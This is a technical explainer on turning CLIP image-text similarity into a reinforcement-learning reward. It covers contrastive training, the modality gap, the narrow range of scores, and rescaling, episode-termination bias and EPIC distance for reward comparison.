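# Turning CLIP image-text similarity into a reward for reinforcement learning

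## How an image and a sentence become a reward

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, is a pair of neural networks whose output measures how well a picture matches a sentence. Since 2022 researchers have used that output to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. They describe the goal in words, take a picture of the current situation, and give the program a higher reward the better the picture matches the description. This way they don't have to write a scoring rule for every new task. The simplest version of the method fails on many tasks, and researchers have tried small mathematical corrections.

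### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step the agent is in some state (for a simulated robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action, such as applying force at a joint. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a single number, the reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives a probability to each possible action in every state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

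The agent's aim, in the standard formulation that Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) give in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, is a policy that makes the expected return as large as possible. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts about 60% as much as the same reward now. An agent rewarded for each step it spends kneeling therefore does best by kneeling early and staying in that position.

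An agent learns only from its reward, so the reward has to match the goal. This is easy when the goal is a high score in a game, or when it is standing up, which the usual simulated humanoid's built-in reward measures by the height of its centre of mass. A reward for kneeling is harder to write, because rewarding a lower centre of mass would also reward squatting and falling over. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, gave their human rater a better criterion: both knees on the floor, no loss of balance, no kneeling in mid-air. A programmer could code this criterion for a simulator that reports every contact with the floor. But a humanoid that starts with random movements will almost never meet it, so the code would also need to give partial credit for getting closer, and the programmer would have to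 do all this work again for another pose, such as the lotus position.

Outside a simulator, a programmer may not have the quantities that a hand-written reward needs. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of lifting an object. The natural reward is the object's height, which is hard to obtain without full knowledge of the scene. Writing rewards by hand also becomes harder as the number of tasks grows. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines thousands of tasks in the video game Minecraft but provides detailed rewards for only a small subset, because writing them all would take too much work. About half of the tasks, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, have no simple test of success.

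Alternatives to hand-written rewards also take labour, because people must demonstrate the task, rate the agent's attempts, or supply a picture of the finished state. A picture can also be too specific. *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022) gives the example of a robot that should go to a chair next to a flowering plant. If the goal picture shows a red chair and a yellow flower, the robot may avoid a blue chair beside a red flower. The sentence "go to a chair next to a flowering plant" covers both scenes and takes little effort to write.

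### CLIP and cosine similarity

To use the sentence, the learning system needs a way to compare it with an image. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers or more, and both lists have the same length, so one can treat them as two arrows in the same space. The usual measure of their agreement is the cosine of the angle between them:

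cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a·b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in a and b. If both embeddings have length 1, the denominator is 1 and the cosine is just the dot product. The cosine runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. For unit vectors, ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2a·b, so a higher similarity means a smaller distance.

The encoders learn which directions to use from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and trained both encoders together, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within a batch, the training task is to work out which text belongs to which image. Let sᵢ be the embedding of the i-th image, tᵢ that of its own caption, and N the number of pairs. The training procedure then minimizes

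L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ·tᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first fraction is a softmax, a formula that turns a list of scores into positive shares adding up to 1. It gives the true caption's share when every caption in the batch is scored against image i. The second fraction gives the true image's share when every image in the batch is scored against caption i. The loss, called a contrastive loss, falls as both shares approach 1, which happens when matching pairs have a higher similarity than mismatched ones.

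The temperature τ controls how much a difference in similarity affects each caption's share. If the right caption's similarity is 0.05 higher than a rival's, its share is about twice the rival's at τ = 0.07, where Radford and colleagues started, and about 148 times the rival's at τ = 0.01. The training procedure adjusts τ along with the encoders, and Radford and colleagues set a floor of 0.01 because training became unstable below it. The encoders can therefore do well in training with small gaps in similarity, which is one reason the gaps stay small when the score becomes a reward.

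### The raw score as a reward

Write g for the embedding of the goal prompt, the sentence that describes success, and s for the embedding of an image of the current state. The simplest reward is

R(s) = s·g

This is the raw score. Putting it to work takes little machinery. In the humanoid experiments of Rocamonde and colleagues, the loop runs as follows:

1. Before training starts, the text encoder turns the prompt "a humanoid robot kneeling" into g. The prompt never changes, so once is enough.
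2. The agent acts under its current policy. The program stores each transition (state, action, next state) without a reward.
3. Once 3,200 transitions have piled up, the simulator renders the states as images and the image encoder turns each image into an embedding s.
4. The program computes s·g for every image and attaches the result to the transition as its reward.
5. A standard learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic in this case, updates the policy as if the rewards had come from the environment. Then the agent goes back to acting, for ten million steps in all, in episodes of 100 steps.

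CLIP stays frozen throughout. The policy does not need the images as input. Sontakke and colleagues gave their policy the simulator's internal state and used the images only to compute the reward.

Each raw score comes from a single still image, which can show that a robot is kneeling but not that it is walking backwards. This limits the goals one can set. The wording of the prompt also matters. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents to open apps on a simulated Android phone and got better results from prompts of the form "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" than from "Open [TASK]". They guess that a description of the finished state suits CLIP better than a command because internet captions mostly describe what an image shows.

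### Where the idea came from

The first attempts came about a year after CLIP, and the results with language were poor. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* (April 2022), Cui, Niekum and colleagues used embeddings to search recordings of a simulated robot kitchen for frames in which the robot had reached a given goal, such as an open microwave. They scored each frame by how its embedding had changed since the start of the run. Of the 25 frames that CLIP ranked highest, 90.8% were correct when the goal was a picture of the same kitchen, 60.7% when it was a picture from the internet, and 9.8% when it was a sentence, slightly worse than the 11.4% expected from picking frames at random.

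Mahmoudieh and colleagues tried the plain dot product of sentence and image as a reward in the same year. It worked for balancing a double inverted pendulum, where the agent did slightly better than one trained on the simulator's own reward. They give that result little weight because the simulator's reward was never tuned for learning from images. The dot product failed on three other tasks (pushing one puck up to another, stacking two blocks, and placing one block to the right of the other). All three depend on the relative positions of objects, which CLIP is bad at distinguishing, and they then trained a modified model.

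In June 2022, Fan and colleagues instead trained MineCLIP, a CLIP-like model, on Minecraft videos. Two groups made the case for an unmodified CLIP in late 2023. Rocamonde and colleagues used its raw score to teach a humanoid to kneel, and Baumli and colleagues used a transformed score for household and smartphone tasks.

The raw score still appears in recent papers. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), on autonomous driving, describes cosine similarity between the image and the language goal as the usual definition of a reward from a vision-language model. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) includes the raw CLIP score among its baselines.

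### Only reward, or one of two

Published results with such scores are easy to misread, because researchers use the scores in two different ways. Some make the similarity the agent's only reward. Others add it to a sparse task reward, one that is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, write the second version as

r = r_task + ρ·r_VLM

where r_VLM is the similarity and ρ sets its weight. They attribute this sum to Rocamonde and colleagues among others, which is a mistake: the humanoid had no task reward, only CLIP. Baumli and colleagues likewise kept the true reward out of training and used it only to check the results. Fan and colleagues did both in one paper. They added a success reward on tasks that the game can check, and relied on the similarity alone for the creative ones.

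When the similarity score is the only reward, it defines the task. If the task is to kneel and some other pose scores higher, that pose is the optimal behaviour, and a better learning algorithm will only find it sooner. When the score supplements a task reward, it mainly has to lead the agent to its first success, after which the task reward can take over. The score can therefore be wrong in many places and still help. However, the task reward requires a way to detect success, which is often missing. A good result from the combined reward is also weak evidence that the similarity score could have specified the task by itself.

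In practice, errors in the supplementary score matter more than this suggests, because it is the only nonzero reward until the first success. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open a door. The gripper moved to where it would be once the door was open, without ever touching the handle, and stayed there. The paper describes this run in one place as trained on the similarity alone and in another as including the sparse task reward. The discrepancy makes no difference here, since the arm never opened the door during training and the task reward would have been zero throughout.

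A CLIP reward can even hurt an agent's performance. Fan and colleagues compared rewards on eight Minecraft tasks with a checkable outcome. Agents with only the sparse success reward beat spiders in 47.8% of trials and zombies in 8.8%. Agents guided by the original CLIP scored zero on all eight tasks. Fan and colleagues suspect that CLIP's signal was worse than no guidance because Minecraft's animals and monsters look too unlike real creatures.

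Sontakke and colleagues train their agent in two stages. In the first, the only reward is a similarity score, which a video-and-language model computes for the whole episode and the agent receives once, at the last step. In the second, the agent trains on the true task reward. Only its performance before the second stage counts as a result for similarity as the sole reward.

In either role, the raw score has two defects. Its dynamic range, the gap between the scores for clear failure and clear success, is small. It also has a task-irrelevant component, which changes with the camera, background or visual style rather than with progress on the task. Researchers have tried five kinds of transformation to correct these defects: rescaling the score or normalizing it within each episode; comparing the goal prompt with other prompts through a softmax; projecting the image embedding onto the direction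 from a baseline prompt to the goal prompt; converting the score to a binary value with a threshold; and rewarding only the change in score from one frame to the next.

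## Why raw scores vary little and vary for the wrong reasons

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but CLIP's scores for real pictures and sentences mostly fall between about 0.1 and 0.35. The scores for success and clear failure may differ by only a few hundredths. Multiplying the score by a large number would give a usable reward if the score changed only when the agent made progress, but a change of camera or background can shift it as much as progress on the task does.

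### How far apart the scores lie

In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) measured the similarity between images from CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and sentences naming each class, such as "a photo of a [class]". Over 15 of the classes, the similarity averaged 0.20 across all pairings and 0.26 when the sentence named the right class. For single photographs, the right class led its strongest rival by a median of only 0.005. Leads this small are easy to overturn. Ren and colleagues also searched for the most damaging words to add to the list of ten class names in CIFAR10, a similar collection. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" cut accuracy by 52.7 percentage points.

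An agent's frames are more alike than these photographs, since they all show the same robot in the same room. A closer comparison is *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images*, in which Neece, Smetana and Khazanovich (2026) generated pictures of roadwork accidents from written accident reports and used CLIP to compare every report with every picture. The 300 matching pairs averaged 0.243 and the 22,200 mismatched pairs 0.178, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 in both groups. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, a mismatched pair outscores a matching one about one time in seven. Neece and colleagues attribute the overlap to the fact that all the reports and pictures are about construction sites. They also had to shorten the reports to fit CLIP's limit of 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have lowered the matching scores.

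Partly wrong descriptions are even harder to tell from correct ones. *FINEMATCH* (2024), a test set of captions that get some aspect of the picture wrong, reports average CLIP scores between 0.30 and 0.35. Ordinary captions score no higher in *Modest-Align* (2025), where scores in four standard datasets cluster around 30 after division by the temperature, or about 0.30 if τ = 0.01. The comparison is rough because the two papers use different pictures. It matters for rewards because "a humanoid robot kneeling" is a partly wrong description of a crouching robot.

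Typical scores also depend on the model and the prompt. In *Mitigate the Gap*, Eslami and de Melo (2024) found that matching pairs from one of those four collections averaged 0.22 with a released CLIP model and 0.42 with a CLIP model they trained themselves on a smaller dataset. *CLIPping the Limits* (2024), a paper on searching driving images with text, reports that the range of scores changes from prompt to prompt, regardless of how well the images match. A score of 0.25 may therefore be high for one goal prompt and low for another.

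### Cones and the modality gap

Raw scores vary little partly because CLIP's embeddings use only a small part of the available space. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 between two photographs and 0.51 between two captions. Random directions in a space of 512 dimensions have a cosine near 0, so these embeddings lie in narrow cones, which Liang and colleagues call the cone effect. The effect appears even before training. In one image network with random weights, the average similarity was 0.99. They trace the effect to the nonlinear steps between the layers of a network, which tend to shrink the angle between any two inputs.

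The images and the texts also occupy different cones. The distance between the average image embedding μ_I and the average text embedding μ_T was 0.82, and this separation is the modality gap. These numbers are enough to estimate the score of an unrelated picture and sentence. The average similarity within a large group of unit vectors is almost exactly the squared length of their mean, so

‖μ_I − μ_T‖² = ‖μ_I‖² + ‖μ_T‖² − 2μ_I·μ_T

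0.67 ≈ 0.47 + 0.51 − 2μ_I·μ_T

which gives μ_I·μ_T ≈ 0.15. A random photograph and a random caption should thus score about 0.15, not far from the 0.178 that Neece and colleagues measured. If the cones had the same center, the figure would be about 0.5.

Cones also compress the differences between scores. A construction in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) makes this easy to see. Take unit vectors x and y that hold only the meaning of an image and a text. Shrink both by a factor δ and add two coordinates, φ with the same value for every image and text, and ψ with opposite signs for images and texts:

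s = (δx, φ, ψ), g = (δy, φ, −ψ), with δ² + φ² + ψ² = 1

s·g = δ²(x·y) + φ² − ψ²

The added coordinates shift every score by the same amount, φ² − ψ². They also take up part of the vectors' fixed length, which multiplies the score differences due to meaning by δ². If the added coordinates take half of the squared length, these differences halve. Real embeddings don't fit this construction exactly, but in the data of Liang and colleagues the mean embedding has a squared length of about 0.5, which suggests a loss of roughly that size.

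Scores vary even less when the images resemble one another. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings* (Restrepo, Martins and colleagues, 2026) measured the length R of the average embedding, which approaches 1 as the cone of embeddings narrows. For CLIP's image encoder, R was 0.69 on a varied set of photographs and 0.97 on chest X-rays. The typical distance of an embedding from the average is √(1 − R²), or 0.72 for the photographs and 0.24 for the X-rays. All else equal, similarity to a fixed sentence would therefore vary only a third as much across the X-rays. The paper didn't test simulator images, but frames from a single simulated scene probably cluster more like the X-rays than the photographs.

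### What the training loss leaves open

CLIP's training does not push similarity scores further apart than necessary, because a low temperature τ magnifies small gaps between them. The softmax takes logits, which are similarities divided by τ, so at the final τ = 0.01, a similarity gap of 0.01 becomes a gap of one logit.

Even a full batch needs only modest gaps. Suppose the right caption leads each of the 32,767 others by the same amount d. Its share is then

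p = 1 / (1 + 32,767·exp(−d/τ))

At τ = 0.01, a lead of 0.15 in cosine similarity gives the right caption 99% of the total probability, so a larger lead would add little. At τ = 0.07, where training began, reaching 99% would take a lead of 1.05, which is more than the gap between unrelated vectors (cosine 0) and identical ones (cosine 1).

Training can lower the temperature τ instead of spreading out the embeddings. If all similarities and τ shrink by a factor of seven, every logit stays the same and so does the loss. A reward that uses the raw cosine leaves out the division by τ that made small differences in similarity matter during training.

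The loss also does not fix the zero point of the similarity scale. Adding a constant c to every similarity multiplies each term in the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp(c/τ), which cancels. The loss therefore depends only on differences between similarities, and scores can rise without becoming better separated. This fits the results of Eslami and de Melo, who also trained a version of CLIP whose image and text encoders share most of their parameters. Sharing raised the average similarity of matching pairs from 0.42 to 0.59, but accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, rose only from 31.4% to 32.1%, and accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 61.5% to 56.9%.

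The zero point can even differ between prompts. Half of the loss compares captions for a fixed image, and Bangachev and colleagues prove that this half can reach its minimum when each image has its own threshold between right and wrong captions. By symmetry, the half that compares images for a fixed caption can reach its minimum when each caption has its own threshold. A reward compares changing frames with a fixed goal prompt, so the caption thresholds are the ones that matter, and they may help explain the prompt-dependent ranges in *CLIPping the Limits*.

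The makeup of CLIP's training batches also matters. The pictures come from all over the internet, so the mismatched pictures for a caption about a kneeling robot mostly show unrelated things. CLIP is seldom trained to distinguish two frames of the same robot that differ only in how its knees are bent.

### The dispute over the gap

Researchers disagree about why image and text embeddings end up apart. Liang and colleagues argue that the two encoders start in different cones because their random initial weights differ, and that the loss then keeps them apart. To test the second claim, they moved the image and text embeddings of a trained CLIP toward each other. This raised the loss at a temperature of τ = 0.01, but at higher temperatures closing the gap lowered it. They also trained two models from scratch. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in one model, and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the other, where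 they had removed the gap before training. The initial gap therefore affects the size of the final one, but the loss can open a gap even when there is almost none at the start.

Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) went further in *It's Not a Modality Gap* by removing the difference between pictures and words. They trained two image encoders on pairs of identical photographs, after first shifting the embeddings so that the two groups overlapped. By the end of training, a linear boundary separated the two encoders' outputs without error. But the centers of the two groups were only 0.06 apart, compared with 0.66 for a CLIP model they fine-tuned in the ordinary way. This is good evidence that the loss alone can separate the groups, but it doesn't show how much of CLIP's much larger gap comes from the loss.

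Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on pairs of differently distorted images of the same handwritten digit. At a temperature of τ = 0.01, the two sets of embeddings separated almost at once. Mager and colleagues argue that, with the softmax, moving all outputs of one encoder away from all outputs of the other is an easy way to reduce the similarity of wrong pairs. When they removed this shortcut by also treating pairs from the same encoder as wrong pairs, the gap shrank even at low temperatures.

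*Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) also points to temperature, arguing that when temperature is learned, the gap closes so slowly that closing it would take an impractically long training run. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reviews other possible causes, including mismatched captions in the training data and an imbalance of information between pictures and texts, since most captions leave out much of what the picture shows. The experiments with identical inputs show that some gap can form without either of these, though they may make it larger.

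The gap matters less for a reward than this literature might suggest. One way to close it is to add the same vector c to every image embedding. Before the embeddings are rescaled to length 1, this raises every frame's score by c·g, where g is the embedding of the fixed goal prompt, so the range of scores stays as narrow as before. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes more generally that the gap has no single consequence or remedy across all tasks.

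### SigLIP and its learned threshold

SigLIP, a family of image-text encoders from Google DeepMind, has the same two-encoder design but a different loss. It treats each pair as a separate yes-or-no question and needs no comparison with the rest of the batch. For image i and text j, with zᵢⱼ = 1 if they match and −1 if they do not, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−zᵢⱼ(sᵢ·tⱼ/τ + β)))

The bias β is a single learned number for all pairs. Adding a constant to every similarity now changes the loss unless β changes to offset it, so the trained model comes with a record of where its zero point lies. For one base-size model, Bangachev and colleagues give 1/τ ≈ 117.8 and β ≈ −12.9, which puts the boundary between match and mismatch at 12.9/117.8 ≈ 0.11. (They print −0.11, which looks like a mix-up of sign conventions: mismatched pairs average about −0.03, so that boundary would count most of them as matches.)

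CLIP has no such threshold, and its loss does not require one that works for all pairs. But SigLIP's cosines are hardly more spread out than CLIP's. Across eight SigLIP models on ImageNet, Bangachev and colleagues found averages of 0.10 to 0.14 for matching pairs and −0.04 to 0 for mismatched ones. The 0.11 threshold is also an unreliable test of success, since matching ImageNet pairs average only 0.097 in the base-size model at the same image resolution. All eight models also have a modality gap, meaning that a flat boundary perfectly separates their image embeddings from their text embeddings.

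### What else moves the score

A narrow range would be harmless if nothing but the task moved the score. To see what else does, one can compare the goal prompt with a baseline prompt, a sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". With b for its embedding, the raw score splits into

s·g = s·b + (s·g − s·b)

The term s·b measures how well the image fits the general description. Like the similarity to any sentence about the scene, it tends to rise when the robot becomes easier to see or the picture looks more like a typical photograph of a robot. The difference in brackets is the prompt contrast, which changes only when the similarity to one sentence changes more than the similarity to the other. The quality of this split depends on the baseline prompt, because progress that raises both similarities equally is counted in s·b. But the split gives a first estimate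 of the task-irrelevant component.

CLIP embeddings seem to hold a good deal of information beyond the things people would name in a picture. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) rebuilt each image embedding from a few concepts drawn from a list of 15,000 common words and two-word phrases. The rebuilt embeddings classified images almost as well as the originals but pointed in noticeably different directions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the missing part reflects factors other than meaning, such as camera orientation and lighting. Some of it may be meaning that short phrases cannot express, such as the relations between objects. Either way, a large part of the embedding can change while the recognizable content of the picture stays the same.

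In robotics, the camera is the clearest example of an irrelevant factor. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares images of five tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, with each task shown from three viewpoints. In a two-dimensional plot, the image embeddings grouped by viewpoint rather than by task. Such plots distort distances, and the paper does not report how much of the variation comes from the camera. With one fixed camera, the viewpoint cannot change the ranking of frames, but it becomes a problem when the camera moves with the robot or when a designer wants to use the same threshold for several cameras.

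Even a run that goes well can produce an erratic score. Zhou and colleagues followed the reward along an expert trajectory, a successful run in which the arm presses a button from above. The raw CLIP score often wavered or fell as the arm approached the button. They also compared the images from the five tasks with the five instructions. Ideally each image would score highest with its own instruction, but the matching pairs stood out only weakly. This is a single button press and a single set of five tasks, though it agrees with the poor results for language goals in earlier robot experiments. (Their own remedy combines fine-tuning with a projection.)

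The score can also miss changes that matter. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested CLIP on scenes with two objects, such as an orange square and a blue triangle, and compared the score of the right caption with that of a caption that swaps the attributes. The right caption scored higher in 50% to 56% of cases on three synthetic datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Yet a linear classifier trained only on the image embeddings identified the right attribute of an object in at least 95% of test cases. The image embedding contains the information about which attribute belongs to which object, but its similarity to the caption barely reflects it. If the task is to put the red block rather than the blue one into a box, the raw score may hardly differ between success and failure, while a shift of the camera changes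 it noticeably.

An irrelevant factor's effect on learning depends on whether the agent can influence it. If the lighting changes at random, some episodes earn more than others regardless of what the agent does. The agent needs more data to detect the effect of its own behavior, but no policy gains an advantage on average. If the agent can cause the change, say by walking to where the background raises the score, it learns to seek the extra reward too. More training then reinforces this behavior instead of averaging it out.

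### A five-frame example

A small episode shows how the components add up. Its numbers are invented but within the range of real CLIP scores. The goal prompt is "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline prompt is "a humanoid robot", and their similarity is g·b = 0.90.

| Frame | What it shows | s·g | s·b | s·g − s·b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing | 0.220 | 0.230 | −0.010 |
| 2 | Standing, after a camera shift | 0.245 | 0.255 | −0.010 |
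| 3 | Crouching | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.005 |
| 4 | Kneeling, against a changed background | 0.235 | 0.215 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Kneeling | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0.020 |

From frame 1 to frame 5, the robot goes from standing to kneeling and the score rises by 0.030. The camera shift between frames 1 and 2 raises the score by 0.025, five-sixths as much, even though the robot's pose doesn't change. Between frames 3 and 4, the robot makes progress and the prompt contrast rises by 0.015, but the score falls because the new background lowers s·b by 0.020.

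Such mix-ups are likely because the two sentences are so similar. The vectors g and b each have length 1, but the distance between them is only √(2 − 2·0.90) ≈ 0.45. If the image embedding changes in a direction unrelated to either sentence, s·b will typically change more than twice as much as the prompt contrast.

As a result, standing in frame 2 earns 0.245, while kneeling in frame 4 earns only 0.235. An agent that had to hold one of these two poses would collect more reward by standing. Multiplying all five scores by ten would widen the difference to 0.1, but standing would still score higher.

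## Rescaling and per-episode normalization

The simplest way to widen a narrow range of scores is to rescale them, replacing every reward r with a·r + c, where a > 0. For example, if kneeling scores 0.25 and standing scores 0.22, subtracting 0.22 and dividing by 0.03 turns these scores into 1 and 0. Rescaling can make training easier, but it cannot change which policy is best when all episodes have the same length.

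### When the best policy stays the same

Suppose every episode has T steps. After rescaling, the return is

G′ = a·G + c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

The second term is the same whatever the agent does, and multiplying by a positive number preserves order, so the same policy still has the highest expected return. This also holds for episodes that never end, where the bracketed sum is 1/(1 − γ). If CLIP scores some other pose higher than kneeling, no choice of a and c will make kneeling optimal.

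The argument fails when the agent can end the episode. Suppose an episode stops once the task is done. An agent that finishes in 10 steps at 0.25 per step collects 2.5, while one that idles for 100 steps at 0.22 collects 22. Discounting with γ = 0.95 reduces these returns to 2.0 and 4.4, but the return is still higher for idling.

Subtracting a constant from every reward can fix this, within limits. In the undiscounted example, finishing has a higher return than idling when the constant exceeds 0.217. But suppose the robot can also end the episode after one step by falling over, for a reward of 0.22. When the constant exceeds 0.253, most rewards are negative and falling over immediately becomes the best option. The usable constants span about 0.04, little more than the difference in reward between success and failure, and they depend on how long the task takes.

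Using raw CLIP scores as a reward favors idling, because the scores tend to be positive and the agent earns something for every step it keeps the episode going. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) measured the similarity of pictures and captions in four collections and never saw a negative value.

The same problem occurs in imitation learning, where the reward can come from a classifier trained to distinguish the agent's behavior from an expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, give an example in which the expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. One common form of the classifier's reward is always positive. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of about 0.77, while an agent that steps back once and repeats the first move gets 1.06, even if the step back gives no reward. They fix this by learning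 a reward for the time after the episode ends instead of setting it to zero.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two errors survival bias and termination bias, and recommends rewards that can take either sign. Allowing both signs is probably not enough by itself, because the bias depends on where the zero point lies. Kostrikov and colleagues describe a reward of this type that tends to be negative early in training, so agents learn to finish episodes early.

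Rocamonde and colleagues avoided the issue by fixing the episode length. In CartPole, one of their test tasks, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and an episode normally ends when the pole falls. Under that rule, any positive reward would teach the agent to balance the pole, so success would not be evidence about CLIP. They removed the rule and ran every episode for 200 steps. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, also switched off early endings in their robot simulations for the same reason. *SeekJudge* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, averages the scores of the steps rather than adding them, so a longer attempt gets no extra reward.

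### Why scale still matters in training

Two reward functions with the same best policy can differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from. One reason is the entropy bonus in Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm used in the humanoid experiments. It maximizes the sum of r + α·H, where r is the reward and H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. Multiplying r by a constant has the same effect on behavior as dividing α by that constant.

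The optimal policy under this objective picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the expected return after that action, including later bonuses. Suppose two actions differ by 0.03 in Q. At α = 0.1, the value Rocamonde and colleagues used for one of their simpler tasks, the agent picks the better action only 1.35 times as often as the other. If rescaling stretches the difference to 1, the ratio becomes about 22,000. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) reports that the reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning in practice, and that the best value varied from task to task.

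Later versions of the algorithm adjust α during training to keep the entropy near a preset target. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), a paper on underwater robots, points out that this removes the need to tune the reward scale. Other reasons to rescale remain.

Most algorithms also train a network to predict returns and use its predictions to improve the policy. With γ = 0.95 and long episodes, standing at a reward of 0.22 per step gives a return of about 4.4, and kneeling at 0.25 gives about 5.0. Kneeling one step later lowers the return by only 0.03. If the network's errors are around 1% of the values it predicts, they are about 0.05, which is enough to hide that difference. Subtracting 0.22 from every reward lowers the two returns to 0 and 0.6, so a 1% error is at most 0.006. The factor a also matters, because settings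 such as the learning rate work best for errors of a certain size.

Scale matters most clearly when the similarity score is added to a task reward, as in r_task + ρ·r_VLM. With ρ = 1, raw scores between 0.22 and 0.25 add up to between 22 and 25 over 100 steps, and that spread of 3 outweighs a success reward of 1. Multiplying the score by a constant is the same as multiplying ρ by that constant, so a ρ from one paper means little for a score with a different range. Gumbsch and colleagues needed rewards between 0 and 1 because their learning algorithm combines new value estimates with ones learned from binary success rewards.

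### EPIC distance, which ignores scale by design

Training an agent is an expensive way to find out whether a reward function is any good. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a way to compare two reward functions directly, the EPIC distance (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It disregards differences that leave the best policy unchanged in any environment: a positive factor, a constant, and potential-based shaping, which pays out the discounted change in some function of the state. The first step removes the shaping by replacing R with

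C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where s is the old state, a the action, s′ the new state, and capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. The second step takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen set of transitions (this ρ is unrelated to the weight above):

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

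A CLIP reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, and Rocamonde and colleagues show that the formula then becomes much simpler. The terms in the expectation reduce to −E[R], a constant, which the correlation ignores. To compare CLIP with human labels, 1 for frames that show the goal and 0 for the rest, one needs only

ρ = √(p(1 − p)) · (m₁ − m₀)/σ

Here p is the share of goal frames, m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of goal and other frames, and σ is the standard deviation of all the scores. In the five-frame episode, with the two kneeling frames as the goal, m₁ − m₀ is 0.0075 and σ is 0.0103. This gives ρ ≈ 0.36 and an EPIC distance of about 0.57, which is not much better than the distance for uncorrelated rewards.

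Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the gap and σ by 100, so the distance stays at 0.57. *STARC* (2023) makes this easy to see by rewriting the EPIC distance so that each reward function is stripped of shaping and then divided by its own magnitude before the comparison. The distance therefore cannot be used to detect that a score is too small for a given α or learning rate. When computed on a set of labeled frames, it also misses a harmful offset in a task that can end early, because the frames do not show when episodes end.

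Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent loses by optimizing the wrong reward. But the bound is loose. With γ = 0.95 and a goal visible in 40% of the transitions, it exceeds the largest possible loss once the distance passes about 0.1. It also applies to optimal policies, which training may not find. Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models as rewards for kneeling. The distance to human labels fell steadily with model size, but agents trained with the three smaller models never succeeded, while those trained with the largest succeeded every time. Model size may not have caused that jump, but no one could have predicted from the distances alone where it would occur.

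### Fixed bounds and calibration

The easiest rescaling uses constants chosen in advance. Hessel and colleagues used CLIP to judge image captions and defined

CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(s·g, 0)

where g is here the embedding of the caption. They had seen cosines from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor 2.5 stretches these to between 0 and 1. The purpose was readability, since the ranking of captions stays the same. They also warn that the factor suits only ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP they used. For an agent it does little. Scores of 0.22 and 0.25 become 0.55 and 0.625, because the factor fits the range of all kinds of pictures and captions rather than the frames of one robot.

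Bounds for a single task can be much tighter. With a lower bound l and an upper bound u, the rescaled reward is

r′ = clip((r − l)/(u − l), 0, 1)

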